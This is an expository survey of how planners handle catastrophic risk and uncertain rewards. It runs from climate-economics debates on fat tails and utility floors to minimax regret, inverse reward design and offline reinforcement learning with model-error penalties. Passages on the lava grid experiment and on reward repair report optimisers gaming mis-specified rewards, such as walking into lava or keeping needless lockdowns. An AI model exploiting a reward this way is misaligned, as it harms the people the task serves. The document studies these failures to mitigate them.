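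Arrow and Priebsch show that marginal utility becomes infinite at zero consumption if relative risk aversion stays positive there. To keep marginal utility finite, economists have to let relative risk aversion fall to zero as consumption does. They must then treat people close to starvation as almost indifferent to fair gambles with the little they have left.

Pindyck accepts that fat tails are possible but caps marginal utility. In his simple model, consumption is $1/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the warming in degrees, and $\eta$ is 2. He compares two probability distributions, each with about a 10 per cent chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of 20°C or more is 1.7 per cent in the fat-tailed distribution and 0.0045 per cent in the thin-tailed one. Without a cap, expected marginal utility is infinite under the fat-tailed distribution and 13 under the thin-tailed one.

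If marginal utility stops rising at 5°C, Pindyck's formulas give 7.9 for the fat tail and 10.4 for the thin one, so the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention. If it stops at 15°C, the figures are 17.0 and 13.0, and the order reverses. Economists therefore can't infer the right policy from the shape of the tail alone. They also have to decide where to cap marginal utility. Pindyck suggests basing the cap on the value of a statistical life or some multiple of it, much as Weitzman does.

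Pindyck adds that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. If society faced 12 catastrophes and would pay 10 per cent of its income to avoid each one considered alone, the total would be 120 per cent of its income. Society must therefore be willing to pay less for each when it considers them together. Weitzman had anticipated part of this objection, and argued that the existence of other dangers was no reason to ignore climate change.

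Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the debate and concludes that the criticism of the utility function is the one that holds up. He suggests replacing it with

$$U(c) = \zeta\left(\nu + \frac{c}{\eta}\right)^{1-\eta}$$

where $\zeta$ sets the scale and $\nu$ keeps utility finite at zero. In a test with a very fat-tailed distribution and $\eta = 4$, raising $\nu$ from 0.001 to 1 reduced the value of a sure unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, further changes made little difference, and Millner suggests that this range might suit fat-tailed risks.

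The new formula gives stable answers because it treats the loss of all consumption as fairly mild. With $\eta = 4$ and $\nu = 1$, it ranks outcomes as the old formula would if everyone had an extra income worth four times today's consumption. Losing everything therefore counts like a 20 per cent cut under the old formula. Relative risk aversion at today's consumption is only 0.8, well below Pindyck's range of 1.5 to 4.

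### Whether the tails are fat

Nordhaus also disputes Weitzman's probabilities. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, which gives an imprecise study as much influence as a precise one. Nordhaus would combine the full distributions first and then find the upper limit. He also estimates a maximum for climate sensitivity from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. The correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature in those records gives a sensitivity of about 10.8°C. This should be an overestimate, because carbon dioxide warmed the planet but warming also released carbon dioxide. Nordhaus suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

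Nordhaus studies the distribution of economic losses using records from 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half over a decade in 1.1 per cent of the observations. The largest declines follow a power law, but in his simplified version of the theorem, their tail is too thin to make expected marginal utility infinite unless relative risk aversion is about 4 or more. These records are a weak guide to a global collapse, because a single ruined country can import food and receive aid from others, and the records include no case in which the whole world was in trouble at once.

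Millner argues that the expected loss can be infinite even if temperature has a maximum. With the usual utility function and $\eta$ of 1 or more, this happens whenever there is any chance of reaching a temperature at which consumption is zero. Standard models avoid this only because their formulas leave some consumption at every finite temperature, even, he notes, one at which blood would boil. But Millner also finds Weitzman's statistical argument for fat tails fragile, because another reasonable way of representing ignorance produces thin tails.

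Some critics accept the theorem but doubt its relevance to policy. Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, point out that the theorem concerns the value of the first small unit of consumption saved for the future. If society could guarantee the future 5 per cent of today's consumption, the worst possible utility would be −20 when $\eta = 2$, and that value would no longer be infinite. Millner replies that climate policy can't provide such a guarantee. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and some risk remains under a wide range of policies.

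### Whose utility, and how many people

Even if each person's utility has a lower limit, society's total may not. In one of Millner's examples, a person's utility is $-(v+c)^{-\varphi}$, where $c$ is consumption, $v$ is a positive constant shared by everyone, and $\varphi$ measures that person's caution. Each person's utility is finite even at zero consumption, but if $\varphi$ varies between people with no upper limit, a tiny group of extremely cautious people can dominate the sum. With $v = 0.1$ and one plausible-looking distribution of $\varphi$, total utility is minus infinity whenever consumption falls below about 27 per cent of today's level. A real population is finite, so its total utility would be too, but a survey of a few hundred people could miss those whose views matter most to the total.

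The usual formula also says nothing about population, although a catastrophe that destroyed nearly all consumption would kill most people. Millner interprets it as an average over whoever is alive. He prefers *critical-level utilitarianism*, which values a population of $N$ people with average utility $\bar U$ at

$$N(\bar U - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is how good a life must be for its existence to improve the world. This usually reduces the weight of catastrophes, because $N$ shrinks as consumption falls. It also gives an empty world a score of zero, while a world of survivors with lives below $\alpha$ scores less than zero. An optimiser using this formula would prefer extinction to a long period of hardship, just as a search with negative yearly rewards prefers a simulation that ends early. Economists who think extinction is worse would have to add that judgement separately.

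### How much a hotter world would lose

All these arguments concern the utility of very low consumption. Whether a model ever reaches such levels depends on its *damage function*, which converts warming into lost output or consumption. DICE, Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy, had a quadratic one in its 2008 version:

$$\text{share of output left} = \frac{1}{1 + aT^2}$$

Pindyck reports that this version gives a 19 per cent loss of output at 10°C, which implies $a = 0.00235$. Millner's figure of 6.5 per cent at 5°C implies a slightly higher value, 0.00278. Weitzman argued in 2009 that an exponential form, $e^{-bT^2}$, would be more reasonable at high temperatures. The table compares the two forms when both give the same loss at 3°C.

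| Warming | Loss, quadratic form | Loss, exponential form |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 6°C | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| 12°C | 25% | 28% |
| 20°C | 48% | 60% |

With Millner's figure, the quadratic losses at 3, 6 and 12°C are 2.4, 9.1 and 29 per cent.

The evidence covers only the lowest temperatures in the table. Nordhaus describes studies of economic impacts as extremely crude, and says that most cover rich countries and few cover warming above 2.5°C. The figures for 6, 12 and 20°C are extrapolations. Weitzman thought economists used the quadratic form out of habit, since almost any curve can fit the small losses assumed at low temperatures. Millner thinks a loss of 6.5 per cent at 5°C is too low, and notes that the planet was only about 5°C cooler in the last ice age.

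The exponential form looks similar to the quadratic form up to 12°C, but the difference matters when the distribution of warming has a fat tail. With $U = -1/c$, the quadratic form gives a utility of $-(1 + aT^2)$, which has a finite expected value if the variance of $T$ is finite. The exponential form gives $-e^{bT^2}$, whose magnitude grows faster than any power of $T$, so expected utility is minus infinity for every power-law distribution of warming, however thin its tail. Weitzman could not prove that his exponential form was better, but he pointed out that nobody could prove it was worse.

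In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, Weitzman (2010) reconsidered how far a quadratic damage function might mislead economists. According to Millner, he estimated an exponent of about 6.7 instead of 2, so doubling the warming multiplies the damage term by about 104 instead of 4. If half of output is lost at 6°C, about 1 per cent would be left at 12°C with an exponent of 6.7, compared with 20 per cent with an exponent of 2.

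The choice of damage curve can matter as much as the choice of utility function. Under the 2008 DICE curve, warming of 12°C lowers utility, $-1/c$, only from −1 to −1.34. If Nordhaus's maximum of 12°C is right, consumption in that model never falls near the levels at which economists disagree about utility. Under the steeper curve, utility falls to about −105. A 1 per cent chance of 12°C then reduces expected utility by 1.04 instead of 0.0034, about 300 times as much.

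### Forecasts and value judgements in one formula

A damage function is partly a forecast and partly a value judgment. Better research could improve estimates of crop yields or heat deaths at 6°C. But Weitzman's version measures "welfare-equivalent" consumption, which also has to cover losses that nobody buys or sells, such as the extinction of species. To convert those losses into a percentage of consumption, economists have to decide what they are worth, however much climate data they have.

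The utility function involves the same kind of decision. Economists can check $\eta$ against behaviour at ordinary incomes but not near extinction, so choosing between an $\eta$ of 2 and 4, or between floors of 0.01 and 0.001, is a judgement about how bad the end of civilisation would be. Economists make that judgement even when they pick a formula because it is familiar or easy to solve.

Weitzman wanted economists to be more open about how far their results depend on such assumptions. Millner wants public debate to settle ethical parameters such as $\alpha$. Publishing the results for several values side by side could serve both aims. For a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction, policymakers would see that society should give up 33, 83 or 98 per cent of its consumption, depending on whether civilisation is worth 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times a year's consumption per person.

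## Planning with a reward that is only partly specified

Economists who publish results for several values of civilisation leave someone else to choose among them. A planner can instead use the whole range. The range defines a set of *admissible* rewards, which are all the reward functions the modellers have not ruled out, and the planner searches for policies that do well across that set.

### Eliminating a policy without pricing collapse

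Policy A returns 12 but has a 0.01 probability of collapse, and policy B always returns 10. Let policy C now be one that returns 10.5 but collapses with probability 0.02. If a collapsed history is worth $x$, the expected returns are

$$A = 11.88 + 0.01x, \qquad B = 10, \qquad C = 10.29 + 0.02x$$

A is better than C whenever $x$ is below 159. Modellers who refuse to assign a value to collapse will presumably still agree that it is worth no more than zero, which is enough to eliminate C. In decision theory terms, A *dominates* C because it is better under every admissible reward. Choosing between A and B takes more information, since A is better than B only if $x$ is above −188.

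Dominance depends on the forecast as much as any other comparison does. If the simulator underestimates A's risk and the true risk is 0.05, A is worth $11.4 + 0.05x$, and C is better whenever $x$ is below −37.

### Minimax regret

Suppose the modellers give at least a lower bound for $x$. The *regret* of a policy under a reward is how far its return falls below that of the best policy for that reward. *Minimax regret* selects the policy whose largest regret over the set of admissible rewards is smallest.

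| Admissible values of collapse | Worst regret of A | Worst regret of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 to 0 | 8.12 | 1.88 | B |
| −300 to 0 | 1.12 | 1.88 | A |

A's regret is largest when collapse is as bad as the range allows, and B's is largest when collapse is worth zero. Minimax regret switches from A to B when the lower bound falls below −376, twice the break-even figure. With only these two policies, it always makes the same choice as an ordinary planner that sets the reward for collapse at the midpoint of the range, so the lower bound determines the choice. Modellers who set the bound at −1000 because it sounded safely large have therefore chosen B, perhaps without meaning to. If they give no lower bound, A's regret is unlimited and B is chosen, as it would be under a rule that puts safety before everything else.

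*Maximin*, an older and more cautious rule, picks the policy with the best worst-case return. It assigns collapse the lowest reward in the range, so it picks B in both rows of the table.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to whole planning problems. They describe a policy by its *visitation frequencies* $f(s,a)$, the total discounted probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$. The expected return is then the sum of each frequency times the matching reward, written $r \cdot f$. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the admissible set and $g$ is any rival policy, the minimax regret is

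$$\min_f\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \max_g\ (r \cdot g - r \cdot f)$$

The formula describes a game in which the planner picks $f$, then an imaginary adversary picks the reward and the rival policy that make $f$ look worst. To solve it, the algorithm finds the best policy against the adversary's moves so far, then looks for a more damaging move to add to them. It repeats these two steps until it finds no such move.

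The planner in this game may also randomise. With the range from −1000 to 0, running A with probability 0.188 and B otherwise reduces the worst regret from 1.88 to 1.53. The method therefore carries a small risk of collapse even when B alone has a lower worst regret than A alone.

Uncertainty about rewards is in some ways easier to handle than uncertainty about the planning model, because the return is linear in the reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this linearity to give a short proof that a planner who maximises the worst-case return needs only a stationary policy, which follows the same rule at every step. Regret is harder to compute. Regan and Boutilier's exact method was practical only for small problems, although an approximation kept the average error well under 10 per cent.

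Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider a finite list of possible models, which may differ in rewards, forecasts or both. They prove that finding even one deterministic, memoryless minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. They also let planners prepare several policies and pick one after learning which model is true. In their tests, preparing two policies instead of one always gave the biggest drop in regret, often to near zero. A forest company could do the same with A and B if a minister or a public inquiry were going to settle the value of collapse before the cutting began. This would suit modellers who think the judgement is beyond their authority.

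### Deciding what to ask next

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide which questions to ask the user. Each question has the form "Is this reward at least $b$?" Like the earlier questions about acceptable risk, it can be posed as a choice between a gamble and a sure outcome.

The simplest strategy is to halve the widest remaining range. Their preferred strategy first multiplies the width of each state's range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's rival policy, visits that state. A collapse worth between −1000 and 0 that a policy reaches with probability 0.01 then gets the same priority as an ordinary state that the policy always visits once and whose reward range is 10 wide.

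They tested both strategies on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. The preferred strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, yet the ranges still had 68 per cent of their original total width. Halving the widest range left only 16 per cent of the width but reduced regret more slowly, because many of its questions concerned rewards that did not affect the choice of policy. In a larger problem about dividing computing resources between two servers, 200 questions brought regret almost to zero while covering only about 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action.

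In the forest example, if the first answer is that collapse is worth less than −500, B is certainly better and no more questions are needed. Otherwise, the next question is whether collapse is worth at least −250. If it is, its value lies between −250 and 0. A's worst regret over that range is 0.62, and many planners would stop there.

Marklund and colleagues think designers would need far more information than this for a highly capable optimiser. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so the earlier example, which needs at least 2.3 million bits, would take at least 2.3 million answers. Regan and Boutilier need far fewer because their server problem is small, and because they assume that more resources never make a server worse off, so one answer narrows many ranges.

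### The written reward as evidence

The methods described so far need someone to supply the range. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead derives a set of plausible rewards from the one the designer wrote. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the settings they had in mind, not as a definition of what is good everywhere.

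Their example is a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designer, Alice, expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks of lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her lava-free map, so we can't infer her view of lava from the reward she wrote.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the written list of weights, $\tilde M$ the training environment and $w$ a candidate for the true weights. The probability of the candidate is

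$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_v)\, dv$$

$\tilde\phi$ lists the average amount of each feature, such as steps on grass, that the robot accumulates when it follows the written reward in training, and $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ is how good that behaviour would be if $w$ were the true reward. $\phi_v$ is the same list for another reward $v$ that the designer could have written, so $\tilde Z(w)$ adjusts for how good the alternatives would have been. $\beta$ measures how skilled the designer is, and $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before anyone saw the written reward.

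The training map has no lava, so the amount of lava is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every $\phi_v$. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the fraction, and only the prior $P(w)$ constrains it. So inverse reward design can't estimate how bad lava is, but it can identify lava as something the written reward was never meant to cover.

In a forest simulator, unlike on the lava-free map, the search can reach a felled forest, and some other reward would have led it there. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and the designer could have written one of two rewards, the first leading to normal management, worth 10, and the second to felling everything, worth $x$. The probability of writing the first is 0.007 if $x$ is 20, 0.993 if $x$ is 0, and practically 1 if $x$ is −1000. If the designer wrote the first, that is strong evidence that they don't want the forest felled, but almost no evidence about whether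 felling it is worth 0 or −1000.

### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, under four conditions:

- **Side effects:** The robot could recognise all four terrains, but lava did not occur in training.
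- **Reward hacking:** The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations:** The robot had no lava detector. It saw each cell as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the known terrains, scored at 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
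- **Classifier:** A program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used the labels.

A robot that took the written reward literally often went through the lava. Robots that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning crossed it less often, and reliably avoided it when they had a direct indicator of each terrain. They also did well with raw observations, even though nobody had built a lava detector. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which could label a lava cell as the target before the robot began to reason about rewards.

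As with the classifier, a forest simulator's summary can omit the information needed to recognize a disaster. If it includes only the year's harvest and the average tree age, a ruined forest may look like a young one, and no inference about the reward weights can distinguish them.

### Cautious planning with many rewards

Once the robot has a range of plausible rewards, it has to choose a route. Maximising the average over the range would discard the uncertainty, because the result is the same as planning with the average weights. If every collapse value from −1000 to 0 is equally likely, this amounts to a price of −500. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights $w_i$ and choose the route $\xi$ with the best worst case:

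$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\ \min_i\ w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

They also tried taking the minimum separately at every step, which is more pessimistic. Suppose nobody knows whether dense forest is 1 better or 1 worse than open forest. For a plan that spends a year in each, this method would assume the bad case in both years, although no single reward makes both years bad. Regan and Boutilier reject step-by-step minimisation when calculating regret because it gives the adversary too much power. Step-by-step minimisation worked better in the lava tests, probably because each terrain needed only some set of weights in the sample that was pessimistic about it, and no single set had to be pessimistic about every terrain.

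The worst case also depends on the reference against which the planner measures each policy, since rewards are relative. If collapse is worth between −1000 and 0, policy A scores −8.12 at worst against B, and B scores −1.88 at worst against A, so the planner chooses whichever policy is the reference. A worst-case planner leaves the reference only for a policy that is better under every plausible reward. Of the references that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average behaviour in training did best, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In a forest, the natural equivalent is current practice, so a company that already runs A would keep running it.

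Caution also makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even good things like the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. A forest planner built this way might prevent a forest from growing healthier than any in the records.

### Asking the designer

Inverse reward design leaves some weights undetermined, so several researchers have added questions for the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the program selects a few reward functions to be as informative as possible and asks the designer to choose among them. In one example, the user of a flight-booking assistant would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight but forgot to put this in the reward, because the best training flight happened to be in the daytime. The program offers two rewards that ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither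 flight is the best available, but the user's choice between them reveals the missing preference.

A forest planner could do something similar by asking modellers to compare two bad outcomes, such as a closed industry and a felled forest, assuming no good plan is available. Some people who won't put a value on either outcome may be willing to rank them.

In simulations, as few as five answers to small, randomly chosen questions led to better decisions in new environments than the original method did, and well-chosen questions did better still. But the answers came from simulated designers who had a complete reward to consult. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that they still can't infer the weight of a feature that never occurs in training, such as lava.

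Other methods therefore change the environments that the designer sees. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them. This took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret than writing one reward for all the environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the program propose new environments that would reveal most about the true reward. In a simple driving task, 14 robotics experts revised their rewards over four rounds. Environments chosen this way led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than random environments or those with the most traffic and obstacles. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

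In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the program collect the environments it encounters in batches, including ones with new features, and ask the designer about each batch. Until it has the answers, it plans cautiously, either for the worst case or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Someone also has to choose that multiple. If collapse is equally likely to be worth anything from −300 to 0, A averages 10.38 with a variance of 0.75, so B is preferred once the multiple exceeds about 0.5. Because the method learns about new features, such as lava, by encountering them, it is acceptable for forests only if those encounters happen in the simulator.

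### Repairing rewards that lead to bad behaviour

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works at least in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that this assumption fails in the four problems they study. In one of them, a reward for managing a pandemic leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, and the resulting policy keeps lockdowns strict even when infections are low.

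Their method keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, it finds the policy that scores highest under the current reward and asks people to compare that policy's histories with those of a known policy, such as an imitation of past decisions. If people disagree with the written reward's ranking, the method tends to lower the score of the history they dislike rather than raise the score of the other. It matched or beat every alternative in all four problems. An advantage for forestry is that people judge the extremes the search reaches and don't have to think of them in advance. However, the preferences were again simulated from a complete true reward.

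*Asking Smarter Questions* starts from demonstrations, then discards the estimated weights of poorly demonstrated features so that only answers to questions determine them. In simulation, this improved results by 13 per cent on average after five questions. However, the discarded weights are reset to an average of zero, and the tests plan with average weights. A collapse feature would therefore have no effect on the plan until the first useful answer, the same default as in an unfinished reward function.

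In a study with 12 people, Merker and her co-authors showed the robot's options in simulation because carrying out arbitrary movements would be dangerous. A safety filter would have removed the danger, but it would also have limited people to seeing acceptable behaviour. The researchers cite earlier work in which rewards learned from such data were too high for behaviour that people reject. A reward learned from foresters who see only plans that a sensible manager might adopt could have the same error.

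### Declining to compare

All these methods assume that people have the missing values but have not yet stated them. Expected utility theory makes a related assumption, called *completeness*, that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone with *incomplete preferences* does neither for some pairs of options. When modellers say it is improper to weigh the end of an industry against timber revenue, they may be reporting an incomplete preference rather than a gap in their knowledge.

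A small improvement can show that such a person is not indifferent. If A and B were equal in value, raising A's return by 0.1 would make A better than B. People who decline to compare A with B will probably also decline to compare the improved A with B. But people who don't know which is better may answer the same way, so this test can't distinguish ignorance from incomplete preferences. Further inquiry should help only in the case of ignorance. A modeller who doesn't know might reach an answer after visiting mill towns or reading about earlier closures, while one with incomplete preferences could learn every relevant fact and still decline to compare them.

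Somebody has to manage the forest, so a forester who declines to compare A and B must still choose one. That choice doesn't necessarily show what value the forester places on collapse. If the forester picks B but would not have objected to a colleague picking A, the choice doesn't show that collapse is worth less than −188.

The same set of admissible rewards can represent either ignorance or incompleteness. Under ignorance, one reward in the set is correct, so it makes sense to assign probabilities to the rewards, ask questions that narrow the set, and limit the regret that would result once the correct reward is known. If the reward is instead incomplete, no reward in the set is the correct one, so the probabilities have no meaning and there is no correct reward against which to measure regret.

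Software that confuses uncertainty with indifference can set a reward by accident. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as near-indifference, which places the reward very close to the figure in the question. If a modeller gives that answer when asked about −500, the software sets the reward for collapse at about −500, and the planner chooses B. If the software had asked about −100 first, the same answer would have led to A.

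Even when preferences are incomplete, a search can eliminate dominated policies and report the rest. Here it would drop C and return A, B and their mixtures. If the company won't choose between policies at random, the mixtures drop out, and the search should keep the compromise policy from the discussion of risk limits. That policy had a collapse risk of 0.005 and an expected return of 10.8, with collapse counted as zero. Neither A nor B beats it at every collapse penalty. An equal mixture of A and B would, because it has the same risk and an expected return of 10.94. Such lists can be hard to compute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar set of undominated policies in their theory, but call it intractable for complex rewards and leave it out of their experiments.

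A gradient search could be restricted to steps that improve the return under every admissible reward. Starting from C, it would have a direction to move in, but it could stop at any mixture that runs A at least 15 per cent of the time, because no further step would improve the return under both a value of 0 and a value of −1000. The final policy would depend on the route the search took, so a planner would need to run it from many starting points and show people the range of final policies.

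A series of permissible choices can leave the company worse off. Suppose it runs A and the admissible values of collapse run from −1000 to 0. Neither A nor B is better at every admissible value, so a new manager may switch to B. C is better than B only if collapse is worth more than −14.5, so B and C are also unranked, and the next manager may switch to C. Each switch was permissible, but C is worse than A at every admissible value. The company can avoid this by keeping a record of the policies it has given up and refusing any new policy that one of them dominates.

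## Keeping the search where the model is reliable

In the earlier example, a planner with the right penalty for collapse still chose policy A over the safer policy B, because the simulator underestimated A's risk. Several methods try to keep the search away from policies whose consequences the model predicts badly. Most come from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new until that policy is in use. Forest planners are in much the same position, since they can't fell a forest just to test a policy.

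### Why searches favour unfamiliar actions

An algorithm that learns action values from records has no data on actions that nobody took. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the estimate for such an action stays at its starting value, and the algorithm may choose the action just because that value was high. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 10, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate will average about 14.6, so the algorithm will usually choose an untried action over a familiar one that is reliably worth 12.

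The standard remedy is *pessimism*, which means subtracting from each estimate an amount that grows with its uncertainty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with learning by trial and error, where algorithms often raise uncertain estimates so that they will try those actions and learn from the results. An offline algorithm cannot test its estimates this way, so optimism only leads it to choose actions that the data poorly support. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents pessimism as the natural approach to planning with a model learned from records. Pessimism is attractive partly because its guarantees require good data only for the states and actions that the best policy visits.

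### Halting or charging at the edge of the data

A 2020 method called MOReL divides pairs of state and action into known and unknown ones. The planner trains several models on the same records and treats a pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. An unknown pair then leads straight to an artificial halt state:

$$\hat P_{\text{halt}}(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is known} \\ 1 \text{ for } s' = \text{halt} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown} \end{cases}$$

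Once the simulation enters the halt state, which has a large negative reward, it never leaves. For any policy, the return in this altered model is approximately a lower bound on the real return, so a policy can't get a high score by entering a region where the model is unreliable.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant in which the halt state has a reward of zero. As with simulations that end early, a zero reward deters the search from entering that state only if ordinary rewards are positive.

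Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the halt with a charge. Their search maximises

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \gamma c$$

where $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action, and $c$ is an upper limit on the size of any state's value. The reasoning starts from an exact identity. The gap between a policy's simulated and real returns equals $\gamma$ times the sum, over every step, of how far the model misjudges the average value of the next state. Nobody knows those values, but the misjudgement can't exceed the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the largest value at stake. Subtracting that product at every step gives a score that the real return can't fall below.

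Suppose yearly rewards lie between 0 and 10 and the discount factor is 0.97. Then $c$ is about 333 and $\lambda$ about 323. If the model predicts a 1 per cent chance of collapse and the true chance could be as high as 5 per cent, the probabilities of collapse and survival could each be off by 0.04. Then $u = 0.08$ and the charge is about 26, more than twice the best possible reward for the year.

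The method's guarantee depends on the value of collapse, even though the method is meant to deal with model error whatever a state is worth. If collapse could be worth −1,000, $c$ has to be 1,000, and the penalty for the same error is about 78. Modellers therefore can't calculate $\lambda$ if they won't put a limit on how bad collapse is. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose $\lambda$, which avoids this problem but gives up the guarantee.

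When both quantities are available, the charge can correct the mistake with policy A. Suppose collapse is worth −500 and the simulator gives A a 0.002 risk, so A scores 10.98 against B's 10. If the risk estimate is known to be too low by at most 0.008, the error could inflate A's score by at most 0.008 × 512, or about 4.1. Subtracting this charge lowers A's score to 6.88, so B ranks higher.

The main theorem in *MOPO* bounds the return lost to this caution. The chosen policy's real return is at least that of any other policy, minus $2\lambda$ times the total error $u$ that the other policy would accumulate in the model. Because the records cover past practice well, past practice should accumulate little error, so the new policy should do about as well or better.

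*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the halt and the penalty as two forms of the same idea. Yu and colleagues prefer the penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This is an advantage for a walking robot, but it is less clearly one for a forest, where the badly modelled step may be irreversible.

### What an error estimate can miss

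The theory assumes that $u$ is an upper limit on the error. Yu and colleagues estimate $u$ by training several neural networks, each of which predicts the next state with a margin of uncertainty, and taking the widest margin. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that such estimates usually correlate well with the actual errors outside the data, but that inaccurate ones often make the resulting policies worse.

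Models that share a false assumption will agree even when they are wrong. In the 2009 forest simulator, for example, a felled forest always grows back. A planner could run a hundred versions with different growth rates, but they would all share that assumption, so their disagreement and the penalty for it would be low. Comparing the simulated forest with those in the company's records would reveal the problem, because no record contains a completely felled forest.

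Low model error also isn't evidence that a state is acceptable. The model reliably forecasts the result of never cutting, so an accurate estimate of $u$ would add no penalty, and the reward for that outcome would still be undefined.

Another gap arises because many of these algorithms simulate only a few steps at a time from recorded states, to stop errors building up. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an *edge-of-reach* state as one that such short runs can reach only at their last step. The algorithm uses the value of that state to evaluate earlier choices but never simulates an action from the state, so the value remains a guess, and the resulting errors can spread to every other state. The gap would remain even with a perfect model. For example, if every run starts in a healthy forest and lasts five years, a forest that takes five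 years to ruin will appear only as a final state.

### Benchmark results and the case against pessimism

Yu and colleagues tested their method in 2020 on D4RL, a standard dataset recorded from simulated robots. The tests covered three robots (a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker), with four kinds of recordings for each. The table shows the published scores averaged over the robots, on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

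| Source of the records | With the charge for model error | Same kind of search without the charge | Penalty for departing from past behaviour | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 20 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| One half-trained policy | 29 | 15 | 53 | 24 |
| Everything tried during training | 53 | 40 | 16 | 21 |
| Half from an expert | 44 | 24 | 38 | 51 |

The penalty raised the average for every kind of record. Its advantage over the other methods was largest when the records contained a wide mixture of behaviour. With records from a single half-trained policy, staying close to that policy worked much better than the penalty. Yu and colleagues suspect that such records contain too little variety for a model to learn from. Forest companies that have followed one practice for decades may well have similar records.

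The last row is harder to reconcile with the theorem. For the hopper, plain imitation scored 112, while the search with the penalty scored only 24. With a rough error estimate and a hand-picked $\lambda$, the search evidently doesn't match past practice as the theorem promises. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that the method often fails to recover expert performance even when the records contain it.

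In two further tasks, the robots had to do something that the records didn't contain. The cheetah had to jump, although its records showed only running. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 on the new reward, while the search averaged 2,971 without a penalty for model error and 4,017 with one. A four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees instead of straight ahead. The best recorded trajectory scored 2,312, while the search scored only 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it. So a penalty for model error can still allow new behaviour, provided that the model generalises well enough to the new states. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since applied the same kind of penalty to real robots.

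Some recent work argues that this caution sacrifices too much. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites evidence that policies generalise better when training covers more states, which pessimism prevents. It instead treats the correct model as unknown, assigns probabilities to candidate models and trains on samples from that distribution. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also takes a Bayesian approach and proves that this approach has the advantage in some cases.

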